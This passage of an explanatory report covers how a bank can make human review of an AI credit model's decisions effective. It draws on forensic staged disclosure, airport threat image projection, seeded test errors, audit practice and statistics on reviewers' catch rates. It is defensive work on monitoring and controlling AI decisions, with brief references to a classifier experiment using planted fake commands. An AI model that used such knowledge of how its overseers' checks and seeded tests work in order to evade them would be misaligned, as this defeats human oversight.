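1. Decide what the review is for. The bank may want officers to stop bad refusals, which calls for doubtful files. Measuring how often the model is wrong calls for a random sample, and keeping officers able to lend without the model calls for routine work. The bank should also write down which errors it expects officers to catch. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed American companies. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), a check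 that works to prevent or detect errors is generally more precise than one that merely identifies and explains differences. An auditor can test whether officers "find any large contract the memo leaves out", but not whether they "review the memo".

2. Choose the few decisions worth a person's judgement. Software can check sums and dates, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend leaving anything that needs no judgement to automated checks. Officers should get the decisions where an error is costly or hard to undo, and where they may know something the model lacks. They also need to see these decisions in time. As Mondaq points out, a review after a transaction has gone through may detect the harm but can't prevent it.

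3. Show the evidence first and record a provisional view. The officer reads the accounts, enters a verdict with a line of reasons, and only then opens the memo. She needs a way to answer "unsure", or she will have to invent a view.

4. Mix ordinary cases with the exceptions. The screen shouldn't reveal which kind she has opened until she has recorded her view, because a flag can change her judgement. Afterwards it should show her why the router stopped the file, so that she can look at that point again.

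5. Schedule unaided work. An officer who knows that a memo is coming may put little effort into her provisional view. On some ordinary files the bank could withhold the memo altogether and compare the two verdicts later. She gets practice, and the bank gets labels that the model hasn't influenced. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

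6. Cap the load. At 20 minutes a file, 500 reviews take about 167 hours. The bank should work out this figure before promising anyone a review, and decide in advance what happens to files that don't fit.

7. Make objecting cheap, and make sure it works. An objection should take no more clicks or explanation than an approval. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead. The bank can check which one it has by objecting to a dummy file and seeing whether the refusal letter goes out anyway.

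### Staged disclosure in forensic science

Forensic scientists have worked out the third step in the most detail. In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner analyses the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. She may then revise her analysis, but only within limits, and she must state how confident she is in her conclusions.

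The order matters because an examiner who has already seen the suspect's print knows what to look for, as in the Mayfield case. Dror (2025) applies the same reasoning to witnesses and jurors in *Biased and Biasing*. He says police should ask a witness whether she recognises anyone in a video, rather than a particular suspect, and jurors should hear a recording before they read the transcript. He also argues that people can't remove a bias by willpower. If so, warning the officer about anchoring is no substitute for hiding the memo.

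Some forensic work involves no comparison between two samples, so Dror and a colleague later extended the method to any kind of information. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turned the extended version into a worksheet. Laboratory staff rate each piece of information from 1 to 5 on three scales: how strongly it sways the examiner towards a conclusion, how open it is to interpretation, and how irrelevant it is to the task. Examiners see low-rated information first and high-rated information late or never.

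Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest the ratings below for fingerprint work. The first and last columns apply the same idea to the bank.

| Item in the loan file | Counterpart in fingerprint work | Biasing power, subjectivity, irrelevance | When the officer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's accounts | Print from the crime scene | 1, 3, 1 | First |
| The model's recommendation and confidence | Computer's ranking of similar prints | 4, 4, 3 | After her provisional view |
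| A colleague's verdict on the same loan | Another examiner's conclusion | 4, 3, 5 | After her final verdict, if at all |
| The owner's age or race | Suspect's age, race or criminal history | 4, 4, 5 | Never |

The computer's ranking is the closest parallel to an AI's recommendation. Examiners need the candidates that a database search produces, but the order of the list also shows which one the computer ranked highest. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner compares the shuffled prints, records her conclusion and only then sees the ranking and similarity scores. She has to document and justify any later change to her conclusion.

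Scores can mislead people even when they carry no information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown offender's face with three possible matches. They judged a face to be more similar when told that the software had scored it highly, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. In all, 74% of participants picked one of the three as the offender, though all three were innocent. A bank that hides the model's recommendation but shows its confidence would therefore still reveal much of the recommendation.

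Staging is easier at the bank than in a laboratory, where a second person has to hold information back. Loan software can keep the memo closed until the officer has typed something. Staging is harder where the reviewer can't avoid the context. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of the literature, finds it unclear how investigators could use the method at a real scene. An engineer who has watched an agent work all afternoon has also already seen the context.

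The bank should let the officer change her verdict freely and record what changed it, rather than strictly copy the limits on revision. The veterinary radiologists who judged first hardly ever changed their answers, even though the AI was more often right when they disagreed. The evidence for the whole method is indirect. Many experiments show that irrelevant information sways examiners, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues present their worksheet without testing whether it reduces laboratories' errors.

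### Planting known errors

Airports have long used threat image projection to test how well screeners detect rare threats. Software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual and then gets feedback. The airport records the share of these images that each screener detects.

The system makes threats appear more often on the screen, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets. It also gives screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide, and it measures their performance. Under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

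The images need to look real for this to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of them. The screeners found 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found far more images unrealistic when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

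Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the projected threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. If screeners caught 98% of the unrealistic images because they looked wrong, their rate on the realistic ones would be about 83%. Screeners could also learn to search for badly merged images instead of weapons.

The scores seem more trustworthy for comparing people, since screeners who detect more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system is still useful, although they rated images and didn't measure whether projection helps screeners catch real weapons.

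At the bank, a seeded error would be a memo with a known mistake. Mistakes the model has actually made are better seeds than changed figures, because an officer who compares the memo with the accounts will catch a changed figure sooner than a missing contract. The bank finds the model's mistakes through complaints, defaults or audits, so this sample is biased because it leaves out mistakes that nobody found.

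Forensic laboratories have tried to make the whole test case realistic. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center submits its own samples as if they were ordinary evidence. Staff first studied how real evidence reaches each section of the laboratory so that the test cases would match it. The test cases check the laboratory's whole system as well as the examiner. Ordinary proficiency tests arrive with different packaging and paperwork, and examiners know they are being tested, which may inflate their accuracy, according to *Blind testing in firearms*.

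A seed must also do no harm if the reviewer misses it. A missed threat image is harmless because the bag contains no gun, and the fake commands in the Claude Code experiment were harmless too. But a wrong memo about a real firm could get its loan refused, so the loan software has to replace the memo with the correct one before any letter goes out. The bank should test that replacement before planting the first seed, and the replacement should still work if the officer forwards the file to a colleague.

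Inventing a firm avoids this danger, but an officer who telephones the owner will discover that there isn't one. Airports face the same limit, since some can use complete images of a bag and threat that experts have checked for realism, but only where the screener can't see the actual bag. A bank that wants officers to call owners will have to use altered memos about real applicants, or closed files that the officer hasn't seen.

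Seeded errors change the review they are used to measure, because an officer who sees more errors will probably object more readily. The bank may welcome this, but her score then reflects how she reviews a queue that contains seeded errors. If the bank stops planting them, it can't assume she will keep catching the same share of errors.

### Dividing 500 reviews a month

Suppose the model from the earlier example decides 10,000 cases a month and sends 500 to the exception queue, and the officers have time to review 500. If they review only the exceptions, they stop 60 errors but learn nothing about the 9,500 cleared cases or their own catch rate. The bank could divide their time differently.

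| Type of case | Reviews | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 300 | Stop errors where they are most common |
| Cleared cases picked at random | 150 | Estimate what the router misses, and keep officers used to ordinary files |
| Seeded errors | 50 | Measure the catch rate |

The officers catch 35 of the 50 seeds, a rate of 70% with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. This shows that they are reading the files, but 50 seeds a month are too few to detect a fall from 70% to 60% the following month. Estimates for individual officers are even less precise. If five officers each get ten seeds, a score of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, so the bank shouldn't rank officers on these scores. After a year of 600 seeds, the interval for the whole team would narrow to about 66% to 74%.

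Without seeds, the bank would know even less about the detection rate. In Jarmak's example, a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points.

The officers find no errors in the 150 cleared cases. This rules out only error rates above about 2%, four times the 0.5% assumed in the example. At 0.5%, almost half of monthly samples would contain no errors. If the rate doubled to 1%, more than one in five would still contain none.

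A year's sample of 1,800 cases would be much more informative than a month's. If officers found no errors in it, the bank could exclude error rates above about 0.17%. A true rate of 0.5% would produce about nine errors. The monthly and yearly limits both assume that officers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 70%, as their results on the seeds suggest, a month with no errors found excludes rates above about 2.8% instead of 2%. The bank therefore needs the seeds to interpret the sample.

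The same 150 files show how often officers object to sound memos, a rate the seeds can't measure. If officers object to six and a second check finds nothing wrong with any of them, the false objection rate is about 4%. Subtracting that from a catch rate of 70% gives a discrimination of 0.66.

This plan leaves 200 exceptions a month without a reviewer. If the bank picks those 200 at random, 40 will be wrong, and officers who catch 60% of errors would have caught 24 of them. The bank could reduce this loss by ranking exceptions by how likely and how serious an error is, and having officers review those ranked highest. If the 300 that officers still review contained 80 of the 100 errors, the bank would miss only 12 errors that officers would have caught.

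Some of the 200 don't need a loan officer, such as a file with a mistyped date, which can go back to the applicant. For the others, the bank can pay for more reviews, make applicants wait or let the model's decision stand. Waiting works only during a temporary surge. If the model's decision stands, the bank should record it as the model's, leave the officers' names off it and tell applicants how to reach a person. Officers should still review a few low-ranked exceptions picked at random, since otherwise the ranking becomes a second router that nobody checks.

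Catching 12 to 24 fewer errors a month is a lot to give up for information. The argument for keeping the random sample is that reviewers can't tell from the exception queue when the router starts to miss more errors. But the sample is small and might take most of a year to reveal the change. A bank with a stable model and a year of good results could reasonably shrink the sample and return some time to exceptions. After replacing its model, the bank should enlarge the sample and spend less time on exceptions.

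### Records that show a review worked

An auditor who sees only signatures can't tell this bank from one whose officers sign without opening anything. Financial auditors have the same difficulty when they assess managers' reviews of a company's accounts. The PCAOB alert says that checking for a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. It also tells auditors not to infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts.

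In the alert's example, a controller at each of a company's four branches compares expenses every month with last year's figures and the forecast, investigates large differences and meets the finance chief to discuss them. An auditor can test this review by repeating the analysis for some of the months, using the same information the controller used. The auditor then checks whether the controller found the same differences and evaluated them the same way, and reads summaries of the meetings to see whether anyone acted.

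The bank could do the same with 20 signed loan files a month. A second officer would get the same material as the first and reach a verdict from the accounts before reading the first officer's notes. The two will sometimes disagree even if both work carefully. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. A single disagreement proves little, so the bank should look more closely at officers whose notes never mention anything outside the memo.

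Repeating the work requires better records than a name and a time. The bank would need to keep:

- the provisional verdict and its reasons, saved before the memo opened
- what the screen displayed, and in what order
- any change of verdict, and what prompted it
- what happened to the loan after an objection

The PCAOB alert adds that when a reviewer relies on a report from a computer system, the auditor should check that the report is complete and accurate. If the bank's software shows officers only 60 of a firm's 80 pages, they could follow the procedure perfectly and still miss the contract.

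These records take effort to keep and read, so organisations often track review time and override rates instead. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. Both patterns are reasons to investigate, but an officer may be faster because she has learned where to look, and a long review time may only mean that she left the file open during lunch.

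Override rates are also hard to interpret, because they depend on both how many errors the model makes and how many the officer catches. Results from seeded cases and from a careful second check of random cases can separate the two.

| Override rate over a year | Share of seeds caught | Errors in the random sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | Unchanged | Halve | The model has improved |
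| Halves | Halves | Unchanged | Officers have stopped looking closely |
| Unchanged | Halves | Double | The model and the review have both got worse |

The last row is the most dangerous. Errors have doubled and the catch rate has halved, so reviewers make the same number of justified objections as before, and a manager who watched only the override rate would see no change.

Turning either figure into a target would make it useless. Officers who must override 3% of memos can pick them at random, and those who must spend ten minutes on each memo can leave it open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues raise this problem with their own monitoring proposals. They add that monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data for other purposes. They suggest that a missed seed should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. An officer who would lose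 her bonus for missing a seed has good reason to hunt for seeds and to object to anything that resembles one.

### When a person makes a better system worse

Human review may produce worse decisions than the model would have made alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (standardised difference −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

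The average covers very different results. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Across the experiments, combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Losses were also typical when the task was to make a decision, and results were better when it was to create something. A credit officer's task is to make decisions, and the bank presumably bought the model because it makes them well.

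Later experiments are less discouraging, but they provide little evidence that human review is worthwhile. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did about as well as the clinicians who used it. In the Claude Code experiment, the testers would have refused almost nothing that the classifier did not also refuse.

A short calculation shows when an officer with the final say makes decisions more accurate. Let ε be the share of memos that are wrong, H her catch rate and F her false objection rate. If every objection reverses the memo's decision, she corrects εH of all decisions and spoils (1 − ε)F of them. She does more good than harm only if:

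εH > (1 − ε)F

For an officer who catches 60% of errors, this sets a limit on how often she can object to sound memos.

| Memos she reviews | Share that are wrong | False objection rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 20% | 15% |
| All memos from a model that errs 2% of the time | 2% | 1.2% |
| Cleared cases | 0.5% | 0.3% |

An officer who wrongly objects to 4% of sound memos therefore improves decisions on exceptions but worsens them on cleared cases. This is another reason to concentrate corrections on exceptions and to use cleared cases mainly for measurement.

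The limits are looser when missed errors do more harm than needless objections. If a missed error does ten times as much harm, the limit for cleared cases rises from 0.3% to 3%. Experiments that report average accuracy usually count every mistake equally, so a combination with lower accuracy could still prevent more harm.

The bank can also have an objection send the loan to a second officer instead of reversing the decision. A mistaken objection then takes extra time and may delay the applicant, but it usually doesn't lead to a wrong decision. The bank keeps most of the benefit of the errors the first officer catches, provided that the second officer judges from the accounts and doesn't simply defer to her or to the model.

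### Dropping the review openly

The bank may show officers the evidence first, give them enough time and make objecting easy, yet find after a year of seeded test cases that they can still barely tell the model's good recommendations from its bad ones. Their signatures then mislead everyone who relies on them. The bank should stop asking for signatures, let the model decide and record the decisions as the model's, as long as the law allows it and someone can notice and undo mistakes in time.

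The bank doesn't have to make this change everywhere at once. Jarmak proposes widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, without counting success in one class as evidence about another. The bank could begin with renewals of small overdrafts, though good results there would be weak evidence about loans to new firms. It could also let the model approve loans alone while people still handle refusals. Applicants are more likely to want to contest refusals, and European data protection law may prohibit the bank from automating them.

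Later audits of sampled decisions would replace the signatures. The auditors should judge each file from the accounts before seeing the model's decision, as a good reviewer would. To rule out an error rate above 0.5%, they must check about 600 random cases and find no errors. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they need about 3,000. If the model decides only 500 loans a year, an audit can't give that assurance, and the bank has a stronger reason to keep people on the costly cases.

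An audit finds errors only after they have happened, so it suits decisions that the bank can reverse. The bank can grant a wrongly refused overdraft the following month, but that won't help a firm that the refusal has already put out of business. It also may not be able to recover a wrongly approved loan once the borrower has spent the money. For decisions it can't reverse, the bank should first look for a better check, such as a second model with a known miss rate or a delay before the money goes out, and should leave the decision to people if it finds none.

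Before removing the officers, the bank should name the manager who answers for the model, give applicants a way to reach a person who can overturn its decisions, and set the error rate at which it will bring back review. It should also decide how many officers will keep assessing loans unaided, so that it still has people who can do the job if the audit finds that the model has got worse.
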